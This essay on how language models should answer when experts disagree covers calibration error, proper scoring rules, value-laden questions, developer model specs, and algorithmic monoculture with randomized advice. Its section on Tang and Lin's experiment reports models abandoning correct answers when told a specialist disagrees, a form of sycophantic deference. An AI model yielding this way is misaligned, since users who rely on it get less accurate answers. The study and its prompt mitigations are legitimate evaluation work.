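$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

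Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 80% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. Its expected calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

A low error does not make a model informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Proper scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. An example is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

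$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest report scores 0.21 on average and a report of 100% scores 0.30. The absolute error, $|p-y|$, looks similar but is not proper. The honest report now scores 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so this rule rewards forecasters for false certainty.

### Calibrated to the world or matched to the panel

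A model that always reports the share of experts who favor an answer as the probability that it is true is calibrated only if 60% majorities are right 60% of the time, 80% majorities are right 80% of the time, and so on. There is no general reason to expect this. The 60% majority was right 99.97% of the time when the experts were independent, but 69% of the time when they were equivalent to ten independent experts. A single number can't generally represent both how the experts are split and how likely the answer is to be true. A model could give both, for example by saying that 60% of experts say yes and that the probability of yes is about 69%.

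Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show the conflict on real data. They used sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, in the same kind of task that Kohli gave the nine models. They imagined a perfect predictor whose probabilities always equal the annotators' shares. Its most probable answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only 75% because the annotators often disagree. Its expected calibration error is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that matched the majority only 74% of the time.

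Calibrating a model better to majority labels may also do little to bring its probabilities closer to the panel's split. When Baan and colleagues adjusted the temperature of RoBERTa's probabilities, its expected calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the shares of annotators choosing each label fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its predictions matched those shares almost exactly.

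They recommend instead comparing the model's probabilities on each question with the share of annotators who chose each answer. Their main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A model that gives 90–10 where the panel splits 60–40 has a distance of 0.3. This works when many people have answered each question. With only one answer per question, the distance becomes the absolute error from the previous section, and a model would score best by putting all its probability on the majority answer.

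Baan and colleagues call their target "calibration to human uncertainty", which is easy to confuse with calibration to the truth. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) object that this target treats the proportion of annotators who choose an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. As a counterexample, they cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that has seen the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% probability just because 10% of people believe in it.

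Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse three targets. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate text will say "heads" as often as people write it in similar passages. A model trained to guess correctly should say "heads" every time, because that is the likelier result. Someone deciding whether to bet would want to know the 60% probability, which neither frequency gives. Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should write the probability in its answer, and that people should not infer it from how often the model gives each answer. This should be the probability that a claim is true, not a description of how opinion is divided. They concede that the probabilities models write are often poorly calibrated, but think training can fix this.

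Their objection to Baan and colleagues seems right for the shape of the Earth but less clearly right for the sentence pairs. Whether one everyday sentence follows from another depends partly on how people understand the words. If 100 careful readers split 60–40, there may be no fact that makes the minority wrong. Baan and colleagues chose the data for this kind of disagreement, and the share of readers giving each answer is a sensible target for such questions. So before using the distribution of expert answers to score a model, researchers have to decide whether the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions.

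### Questions that may have no correct answer

If no fact makes either choice for the newborn correct, the physicians' votes can't be evidence that one is correct. With $p = 0.6$, the odds formula still converts a 14–11 vote into odds of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ to 1, or a 77% chance that continuing treatment is "correct", but it is unclear what "correct" would mean here.

Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems need only a standard of correctness that exists before the vote, which could be a principle a society has already settled on. In the newborn case, law and hospital policy allow either course, so they don't supply such a standard. Even someone who believes in moral facts has no agreed set of correct answers for estimating how often physicians are right, or for weighting their opinions as Cooke does.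 And physicians who trained in the same hospitals may share moral views for reasons unrelated to whether those views are true.

The methods still apply to the factual parts of the question. Physicians can estimate the probability that the baby will survive, or survive with a severe disability. Researchers can pool those estimates and check them against what happened to similar babies. Anyone deciding for the baby can then combine the result with their own view of which outcomes are acceptable.

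The share of experts who give each answer is a fact about the experts surveyed. If a model's answer is that 56% of physicians would continue treatment, researchers can measure how far that is from the true figure. But a close match isn't a sign that the model gives good moral advice.

Votes can be better evidence when people judge what is good for themselves. If each voter is more likely than not to recognise the better option for themselves, then under assumptions like Condorcet's, the majority tends to choose the option that is better for most of them. That option may still be worse overall if the minority has much more at stake. This reasoning doesn't apply to the physicians, because they are voting about somebody else's child.

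List notes that when it is unclear whether a question has a true answer, there can be good reasons to care about the proportion of votes instead of the margin. Requiring a large majority protects minorities and makes a decision more legitimate. A 507–493 vote can be stronger evidence than a 12–0 vote on a factual question, but on a question of values it means that nearly half of the panel objects.

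## Answering one person: a single answer or an account of the disagreement

Suppose experts divide 60/30/10 among three answers to a factual question, and suppose these shares are also the probabilities that each answer is right. (Shares and probabilities usually differ, but equating them keeps the arithmetic simple.) A model that always gives the most popular answer is right 60% of the time. A model that picks an answer at random in proportion to the shares is right only when its pick happens to match the truth:

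$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$$

No other set of shares would make random picking the better policy. If $p_{\max}$ is the largest share, then

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max} \sum_i p_i = p_{\max}$$

and the two sides are equal only if every answer with any support has the same share. The gap can also be much wider than 14 points. When the 100 independent experts in the earlier example split 60–40, the majority's answer was almost certainly right, but a model that sampled from the split would be right only about 60% of the time.

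Giving only the top answer has a different drawback. Suppose a forager sends a model a photograph of a mushroom that 60% of mycologists would identify as a tasty edible species, 30% as a harmless one with no flavour, and 10% as a deadly one. If a good meal is worth 1 point and poisoning loses 1,000, eating the mushroom has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -99.4$ points. The forager would eat the mushroom after hearing only the most likely identification, but would throw it away after hearing all three.

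A reader who knows the whole distribution of expert answers can still follow the most common one, or choose at random as a sampling model does. So for an ideal reader, an account of the split is at least as good as any single answer, and sometimes much better. Silent sampling hides the split and also gives a worse answer. The reader could estimate the shares by asking repeatedly, but estimating the 60% to within 10 points would take about 90 conversations, when the model could have stated it in one sentence.

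### Where the argument weakens

Real readers may misuse a stated split, as when someone who dreads surgery follows the 10% of surgeons who advise against it. If a fraction $f$ of readers choose the 10% answer and the rest follow the majority, a share of $0.6 - 0.5f$ get the right answer. Stating the split would therefore do as badly as silent sampling only if at least 28% of readers chose the 10% answer. But it does worse than giving only the most common answer if any reader chooses the 10% answer, unless other readers gain from knowing the risks, as the forager did. The case against sampling is therefore much stronger than the case against a single answer.

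The disagreement can also have no effect on what the reader should do. Three mechanics may disagree about which part of a car's brakes has failed but all advise against driving it. Someone deciding whether to set off needs only the advice. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in the choices people make with it. That value is zero for the driver and 99.4 points for the forager. A rough test is whether any of the plausible answers would lead the reader to act differently.

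A frightened person may not take in percentages, and others will read "60% of experts" as "60% likely to be true". "About six in ten surgeons would operate" is harder to misread because it is plainly about surgeons. If the answer goes to a computer program that accepts only one label, the model should give the most common expert answer, since sampling from the experts' answers would lower its accuracy from 60% to 46%.

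The calculation doesn't apply to questions of values, because no answer has a probability of being right. If the model just advised the newborn's parents to continue treatment, it would pass on the preference of a narrow majority of physicians. Giving them only the 14–11 split wouldn't help much more, because they would learn that doctors can defend either choice but not which one fits what they care about. To work that out, they need the reasons on each side, so an account of a disagreement about values has to include them.

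### A procedure for choosing the form of the answer

These considerations suggest four questions to ask about any request where experts might disagree:

1. Is the matter settled? If somebody can check the answer directly, or the great majority of relevant experts accept it on good evidence, the model should give it plainly. Describing the dissent would take up the reader's attention and suggest more doubt than the evidence supports.
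2. Is the dispute about evidence or about values? If it is about evidence, the model should give the leading answer, how likely it is to be right, and what would settle the matter. If it is about values, the model should describe the options and the reasons for each, and help the reader weigh them.
3. Does the reader need a decision, and how soon? If the need is urgent, the reply should start with something to do. One course is often acceptable whichever expert is right, or has a much milder worst outcome than the others.
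4. Is the minority view reasonable, or merely present? A view is merely present if some people with the right qualifications hold it. It is reasonable if it rests on evidence that the majority hasn't answered, or on a value that a thoughtful person could hold. Only reasonable views need space in the reply.

Many disputes involve both evidence and values, and a model can separate the two. In a discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed doing this instead of vaguely presenting both sides. The model would identify which claims are empirical and make its advice on the rest depend on what the reader values.

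Deciding which views are reasonable is the hardest step to automate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar replies, and polling people again on which groups are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. Developers could also list the unreasonable answers and use a second model to check whether a reply implies any of them. A minimum level of support is easy to apply, but it can't distinguish five physicians who thought carefully from five who misread the case. Asking experts to judge reasonableness directly would help, though Sorensen and colleagues note that this may be difficult at scale.

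### Four cases

When a reader with a cold asks whether antibiotics will help, the model should answer "no", because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The question would still be settled even if 30% of doctors would prescribe an antibiotic anyway. Some of them may prescribe it because patients insist, even though they don't think it works. The model could add which symptoms suggest a bacterial infection.

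Few of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed supported a US government guarantee of a job for everyone, although most of the public did. The economists' low support does not establish an expert consensus against the policy, because support depends on values as well as forecasts, and the two groups' forecasts were fairly similar. Economists who didn't support the policy may also have been unsure rather than opposed. A good reply would report how far economists agree on each factual question, such as what the programme would cost and whether it would draw workers away from private employers. It would then explain that the choice also depends on how much weight the reader gives to secure work compared with lower taxes or other uses of the money. For someone who had to make a recommendation, the reply could offer a conditional one for each set of priorities.

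The newborn's parents have to decide today whether she moves to palliative care, but the decision is still a question of values rather than evidence. The model should tell them that the law and hospital policy allow either course and that physicians are split almost evenly. It should explain what doctors can and cannot predict about her future, and why some would continue treatment and others would not. The doctors can continue today and reconsider later, whereas removing the breathing tube will probably lead to her death. A physician who favours comfort care could reply that waiting puts the baby through more procedures. Her parents already want to continue, and the model can truthfully tell them that many physicians would support this, as long as it doesn't hide that many others would not.

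The last case is urgent. Someone writes that a friend is having a severe allergic reaction, used an adrenaline injector five minutes ago, and is no better. Guidelines differ on how long to wait before a second dose, with figures from about 5 to 15 minutes. The model should tell the person to call an ambulance and give the second injector now, rather than give them the range. An unnecessary second dose usually causes a racing heart and shaking, but going without a necessary one can be fatal, so acting at the early end of the range is safer. The model can explain the differences between guidelines once the danger has passed.

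### False balance

In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether accurate counts of expert opinion prevent false balance. Participants saw how many economists on a panel took each side of various issues. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments distorted these readers' impressions of how much the economists agreed, even though the correct counts appeared beside the comments.

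This result suggests that Sorensen and colleagues' remedy of stating the support for each answer may not be enough. A model that writes "97% of economists disagree" and then gives each side a paragraph may still leave the reader thinking that the profession is split. The length of each part probably matters as well as the numbers. When experts overwhelmingly favor one answer to a factual question, it seems safer to explain in words what the count means ("almost all economists reject this") and give the minority's argument only to readers who ask. However, Koehler studied people reading short summaries. A chatbot's user can ask follow-up questions, which might reduce the effect or give the minority view even more space.

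The same remedy would be wrong in the newborn's case. The parents mostly need the reasons, and counts without arguments would give them little help.

### False consensus

The opposite mistake is to present a disputed answer as the experts' shared view, as in the earlier example of "surgeons recommend drugs alone". This is harder to notice than false balance, because a reader who gets one confident answer doesn't learn that there is a dispute and has no reason to look further or get a second opinion. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that language models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that the advice affects users' judgments.

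The Brier score, introduced above, lets us compare the two mistakes directly. A reader who believes an answer with probability $p$ when the right probability is $q$ loses $(p-q)^2$ on average compared with a reader who has the right figure. If a reply about a 97% certain claim leaves the reader at 50%, the loss from false balance is $0.47^2 \approx 0.22$. If a reply about a 60% claim leaves the reader at 95%, the loss from false consensus is $0.35^2 \approx 0.12$. But false consensus can also be the larger mistake. Treating a 55% claim as certain gives a loss of 0.20, while treating an 80% claim as an even split gives a loss of 0.09.

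False consensus can also hide the evidence that later changes experts' minds. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren correctly argued that a bacterium caused many of them. A reply that left out their view would have matched the consensus but kept a patient from hearing about a treatable cause. Most lone dissenters are wrong, so this example isn't a reason to report every dissenting view. But Marshall and Warren had cultured the bacterium from patients and made a claim others could test, and that kind of support makes a minority view reasonable.

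False consensus does a different kind of harm when the dispute is about values. A reader who would choose comfort care, but is told only that "doctors recommend continuing", may conclude that their own view is a mistake. More evidence would not reveal the problem, because there was no factual error.

Writers often leave out disagreement because they fear that readers will stop trusting the source. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people noticed uncertainty when a text stated it. A numerical range reduced their trust in the figures and the source only slightly, while vague verbal statements that the number was uncertain reduced it more. The experiments concerned uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures, so they don't show how people react to a split among experts. But they suggest that "14 of 25 physicians" would reduce trust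 less than "experts are not sure".

### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, issued on October 29, 2026, is organised around five values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Two of the five values bear on expert disagreement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

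In the new text, OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may instead raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, which fits the newborn case well. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an earlier revision, from August, that is relevant to settled questions. It clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Which antibiotic should I take for my cold?"

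It is less clear how much these rules settle in practice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It also reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that replies could follow users' preferences more closely. If those preferences include how much detail to give, a user who likes short answers may be less likely to hear about a disagreement.

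Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes evidence from values, much like the procedure above. Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer an opinion on the most divisive ones. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even if some people will not welcome it. Mowshowitz writes more broadly that OpenAI's values work as rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic therefore relies more on the model to judge which questions are really contested.

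The US government's rules cover only the language models that federal agencies buy. A July 2025 executive order set out two "unbiased AI principles", and the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on them that December. One principle is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other is ideological neutrality, which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

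All three approaches would let a model answer "no" about antibiotics and describe both sides of the job guarantee. They differ more on findings that are well supported but politically charged. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude should state such a finding plainly if the evidence is strong enough. The federal principles favour accuracy too, but they also require neutrality, and an official may have to judge whether a statement is a scientific finding or a partisan claim. The federal principles offer little guidance on the newborn case because it hardly involves partisanship, but OpenAI's passage on agency applies to it directly. Neither the constitution nor the federal principles specify what share of experts must agree for a question to be settled.

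### When an expert disagrees with the model

After correctly giving a settled answer, a model may be told that an expert disagrees. The expert's opinion could be a reason to reconsider, but one dissenter does not make a settled question open. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how well models handle this.

They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to determine the answer. They had removed questions whose correct label was "maybe" or "neutral". A model answered each question, then reconsidered its answer in three separate trials. In one, it received no other opinion. In another, it was told that a second AI assistant had given the opposite answer. In the third, it was also told that this assistant specialised in the subject. The second assistant gave no reasons.

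The table shows what happened when the specialised assistant disagreed. The last four models are newer, but Tang and Lin tested them on only 250 questions and with different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the first five.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | −11.0 |
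| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | +0.4 |

Every model was more willing to change wrong answers than right ones, yet eight of the nine lost accuracy, because they had many more right answers to lose. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o-mini would get 870 right and 130 wrong at first. It would then abandon about 147 right answers and correct about 37 wrong ones, for a net loss of 110. In general, if a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons right answers at rate $h$ and corrects wrong ones at rate $b$, reconsidering helps only if

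$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

A model that is right 90% of the time improves by revising its answers only if it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. GPT-4o-mini needed a ratio of 6.7, but its ratio was 1.7. Only Claude Opus 4.8 passed its threshold, by rarely changing its answers. It corrected four wrong answers and abandoned three right ones, too few changes to show a real improvement.

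Some newer models were no better at resisting. GPT-5.6 Terra abandoned 5.8% of its right answers when the other assistant had no label and 12.6% when it was labelled a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 4, most of the increase came from the disagreement itself. It abandoned 5.7% of its right answers when asked to reconsider, 22.0% after an anonymous disagreement, and 23.3% after a specialist's. To isolate the effect of the label, Tang and Lin also gave models the same argument from an anonymous source and from a specialised one. The specialist label made three older commercial models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often, and the four newer models 2 points more often on average.

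Some deference to an expert would be rational. A model that is right 90% of the time has 9 to 1 odds of being right. If an independent expert who is also right 90% of the time disagrees, the odds fall to even, and if the expert is better than that, the model is more likely to be wrong. But in this experiment the other assistant always gave the opposite answer, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. The models couldn't know that, but they had the excerpt, which was meant to settle the question, and a contrary answer alone added no evidence to it.

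Models also had to answer yes or no. In a real conversation, a model could keep its answer, mention that a specialist disagrees and ask for the specialist's reasons. The experiment does not show how often models would do this.

People's professional titles have a similar effect. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 openly available models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line stating which answer a certain person favoured. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right without any hint. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered this by 1.9 points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6 points and made the model more confident overall. A correct suggestion from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points. By these figures, deferring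 to physicians improves the model's accuracy if their suggestions are right more than about 48% of the time. A weak model loses less by deferring, because fewer of its own answers are right. Mammen and colleagues read the models' choices from their answer probabilities, without letting them reason in writing first, so the results may overstate how readily the reasoning models would defer in normal use.

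Simple changes to the prompt can help. When Tang and Lin described the specialist as someone who "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. When they told three of the older models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change, the models abandoned 76 right answers instead of 171 and corrected 45 wrong ones instead of 39. The instruction worked less well when the specialist gave an argument. If the argument supported the wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 still moved to that answer 20.2% of the time, down from 24.7%, and the four newer models showed no significant change.

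## Answering many people: should the answers vary as experts do

For a single reader, picking at random from the experts' answers can't beat giving the most popular one. But when one model replaces many advisers, any mistake it makes reaches everybody who asks. Varying the answers might then keep everyone from getting the same wrong one.

Suppose that 1,000 patients with the same illness must choose between treatments A and B. One treatment is better for all of them, and the probability that it is A is 0.6. A model that always recommends A gives 600 correct answers on average, but the actual number will be either 1,000 (with probability 0.6) or zero (with probability 0.4). If the model instead recommends A to a random 60% of patients and B to the rest, about 600 get the right advice if A is better and about 400 if B is better:

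$$0.6 \times 600 + 0.4 \times 400 = 520$$

Luck in the draws shifts these numbers by about 30 either way, so the total almost never falls far below 400. Sampling costs 80 correct answers on average, and it rules out the case in which everyone gets the wrong treatment. Other splits offer other terms:

| Patients told to take A | Correct if A is better | Correct if B is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
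| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| 700 | 700 | 300 | 540 |
| 600 | 600 | 400 | 520 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Sampling protects against being wrong for every patient, but that risk exists only because the same treatment is right for everyone. If the better treatment varied independently from patient to patient, always recommending A would almost certainly give between 570 and 630 correct answers. Sampling would still give 80 fewer correct answers on average, with no such risk to prevent.

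### Which losses justify the insurance

If harm adds up, so that 1,000 wrong treatments are 1,000 times as bad as one, varying the answers to avoid the worst case isn't worthwhile. It can be worthwhile only when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. Suppose that patients who get the wrong treatment need intensive care, and that the region's hospitals can cope with 750 of them but not with 1,000. Let $C$ be the extra harm from overwhelming the hospitals, measured as an equivalent number of wrong treatments. The expected harm is then $400 + 0.4C$ if the model always recommends A, and 480 if it splits its recommendations 60–40. The split is better if $C$ is more than 200.

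Even then, telling 700 patients to take A would be better than a 60–40 split, because it would also protect the hospitals and would give up only 60 correct answers instead of 80. The right amount of variation depends on the losses, and there is no general reason for it to match the split among experts.

There is one neat exception. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong answers, and a share $s$ of patients are told to take A, the expected harm is proportional to

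$$0.6(1-s)^2 + 0.4s^2$$

which is lowest at $s = 0.6$. (This is the Brier score again, with the share of patients in place of the forecast.) But the 0.6 here is the probability that A is better, which usually differs from the share of experts who favour A. With the 100 independent experts from the earlier example, a 60–40 split would make A almost certainly better, and practically every patient should take it.

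Sampling answers to insure against a mass failure also lowers the individual patient's chance of getting the right advice from 60% to 52%. The benefit goes to the people who would have to deal with such a failure. A model that samples without telling patients therefore lowers each patient's odds for the sake of others.

### When everyone relies on the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a rare shock will make them all fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

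In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

An algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators can still make hiring worse overall if every firm uses it. Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, only one of whom is good. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either doesn't rank the good candidate first, second and third place are equally likely. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, and the good one is among them 80% of the time. If each uses its own evaluator, one of them hires the good candidate about 81% of the time,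 because the second firm's evaluator can pick the good candidate when the first firm's did not. Yet each firm improves its own chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other firm already uses it, switching raises a firm's chance of getting the good candidate from 37.5% to 40%.

The loss in this example is small, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the good candidate first more than 62.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is also limited: it shows that under two fairly natural conditions there is always some more accurate algorithm that makes both firms worse off, but it doesn't show that most such algorithms do. Later work is mixed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets.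 *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) studies the effects on applicants and finds that more correlated rankings make the outcome more efficient, but can widen the gap between groups if the rankings are more correlated for one group than for another.

The harm in the hiring model comes from competition, since two firms can't hire the same person. Patients asking about an illness don't compete this way, because they can all use the same correct answer. The argument fits better where a model sends everyone towards the same limited thing, such as a restaurant, a flat or a company's shares. Markets may partly correct this. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models chose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. The models agreed extremely closely at first, but how long this lasted depended on the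 market's institutions.

### Sharing out scarce goods

Monoculture can also hurt particular people. A good applicant whom one lender turns down for a poor reason can try another, but if every lender uses the same model, they will all turn the applicant down for that reason. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they share a ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview, compared with $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ if each employer draws names at random.

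Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries both for these reasons and for fairness. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person can have a *claim* to a good, meaning that fairness requires giving it to them. If two patients need the same kidney and would have a 51% and a 49% chance of surviving with it, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's nearly equal claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives both a chance.

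The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery could be very unfair when claims are unequal. If one patient had a 99% chance of survival and the other had 1%, it would be terrible for the second to win. Jain and colleagues therefore propose giving some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off. In one of their simulations, with more than two decision-makers, this reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%, while the benefit from the places fell by about 2%.

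One of their methods comes close to distributional pluralism. They trained 11 models on different samples of Swiss unemployment records to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year. Everyone ranked in the top quarter by all 11 models got a place on a support programme. The remaining places went by lottery, with each person's chance weighted by the share of models that ranked them in the top quarter. With one type of model, the lottery assigned 32% of the places, and the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

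A split among human experts could provide the weights in the same way, if each expert had judged who should get a place. But the argument depends on scarcity, and good advice isn't scarce, so the argument gives no reason to tell some patients to take A and others to take B. Jain and colleagues also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately instead of comparing claims. They don't accept the ordinary inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a planned lottery either, because that inconsistency can do the most harm to people who already face bias.

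### Disagreement and discovery

Research gives a better reason to want people to act differently from one another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the evidence in 1787 favoured the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment then reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch sides at once. Each chemist would be acting reasonably, but the community would be neglecting a theory almost as likely to be true.

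Kitcher then works out how a community should divide its effort between two methods of solving a problem. If $n$ people use method $i$, it succeeds with probability

$$p_i(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work. With $N$ people in total, the best number to put on method 1 is

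$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

If $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.05$, then out of 100 researchers, 55 should use the better method and 45 the worse one. Their combined chance of success is about 74%, compared with 50% if everyone used the better method. With ten researchers, all should use the better method. As with the patients, the best split depends on the situation and need not match the split in opinion.

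If 1,000 research groups asked the same model which approach to try and always got the same answer, this kind of diversity could disappear. But Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A chemist can think phlogiston is the less likely theory and still work on it because too few others do. A model could therefore give every group the same assessment of the evidence but suggest different projects, and explain when it suggests a less promising approach because hardly anyone is trying it.

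In computer models by Kevin Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, scientists learn from one another's results, and communities with fewer connections could do better because an unlucky early result didn't persuade everybody to drop a good idea. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, re-examined these models and found that the benefit was not robust to changes in their settings. The broader idea that temporary diversity helps groups has held up better. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many methods that help groups find good solutions work by keeping several solutions in play for a while before the group agrees.

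The usual historical example is the ulcer bacterium that Marshall and Warren identified. On the standard account, researchers gave up on a bacterial cause in the mid-twentieth century mainly because of one large study by a prominent gastroenterologist. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann re-examine that account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, so the case is better used as an illustration than as evidence. In any case, the answers have to stop varying at some point. Now that doctors know about the bacterium, a model that still gave some patients only advice about stress would only do harm.

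### Objections to varying advice

The most familiar objection to varying the answers is that like cases should be treated alike. If two patients with the same illness and priorities ask on the same day, it is hard to justify recommending treatment A to one and treatment B to the other.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat this kind of variation between professionals as error. At one insurance company, they asked underwriters to price the same cases. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. For numerical judgments, they use a standard formula:

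$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose the best dose of a drug is 10 mg, and doctors' recommendations average 12 mg with a standard deviation of 3 mg. A model that always gives the average has a mean squared error of $2^2 = 4$. A model that samples from the doctors' recommendations has a mean squared error of $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$, because it reproduces their shared bias and adds their noise. Kahneman and his co-authors make an exception for research teams working on the same problem, because they want those teams to try different approaches. So their objection to noise applies to the patients but not to Kitcher's scientists.

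The advice patients get already depends on which doctor is on duty, but that is a reason to reduce the role of chance where possible, not to build it into a model. A doctor who recommends B can usually explain what led to that view, and the patient can challenge it. If a model recommends B because of a random draw, it can still write a persuasive case for B, but it would have written an equally persuasive case for A if the draw had gone the other way.

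A patient who learned this could reasonably object. Patients can also easily get around sampling by asking again. If a model recommends A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a patient who prefers B and asks the same question in up to three new conversations has a $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$ chance of hearing B at least once.

Society can get variety in other ways. If the model gives everyone the same account of the options, people can still choose differently according to their own circumstances and values. This seems clearly better for families like the newborn's, because their decisions would then vary for their own reasons instead of at random.

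Variety could also come from several models, each of which answers consistently, but only if people use models that give different answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for ideas. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models also gave strikingly similar answers. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than one would expect.

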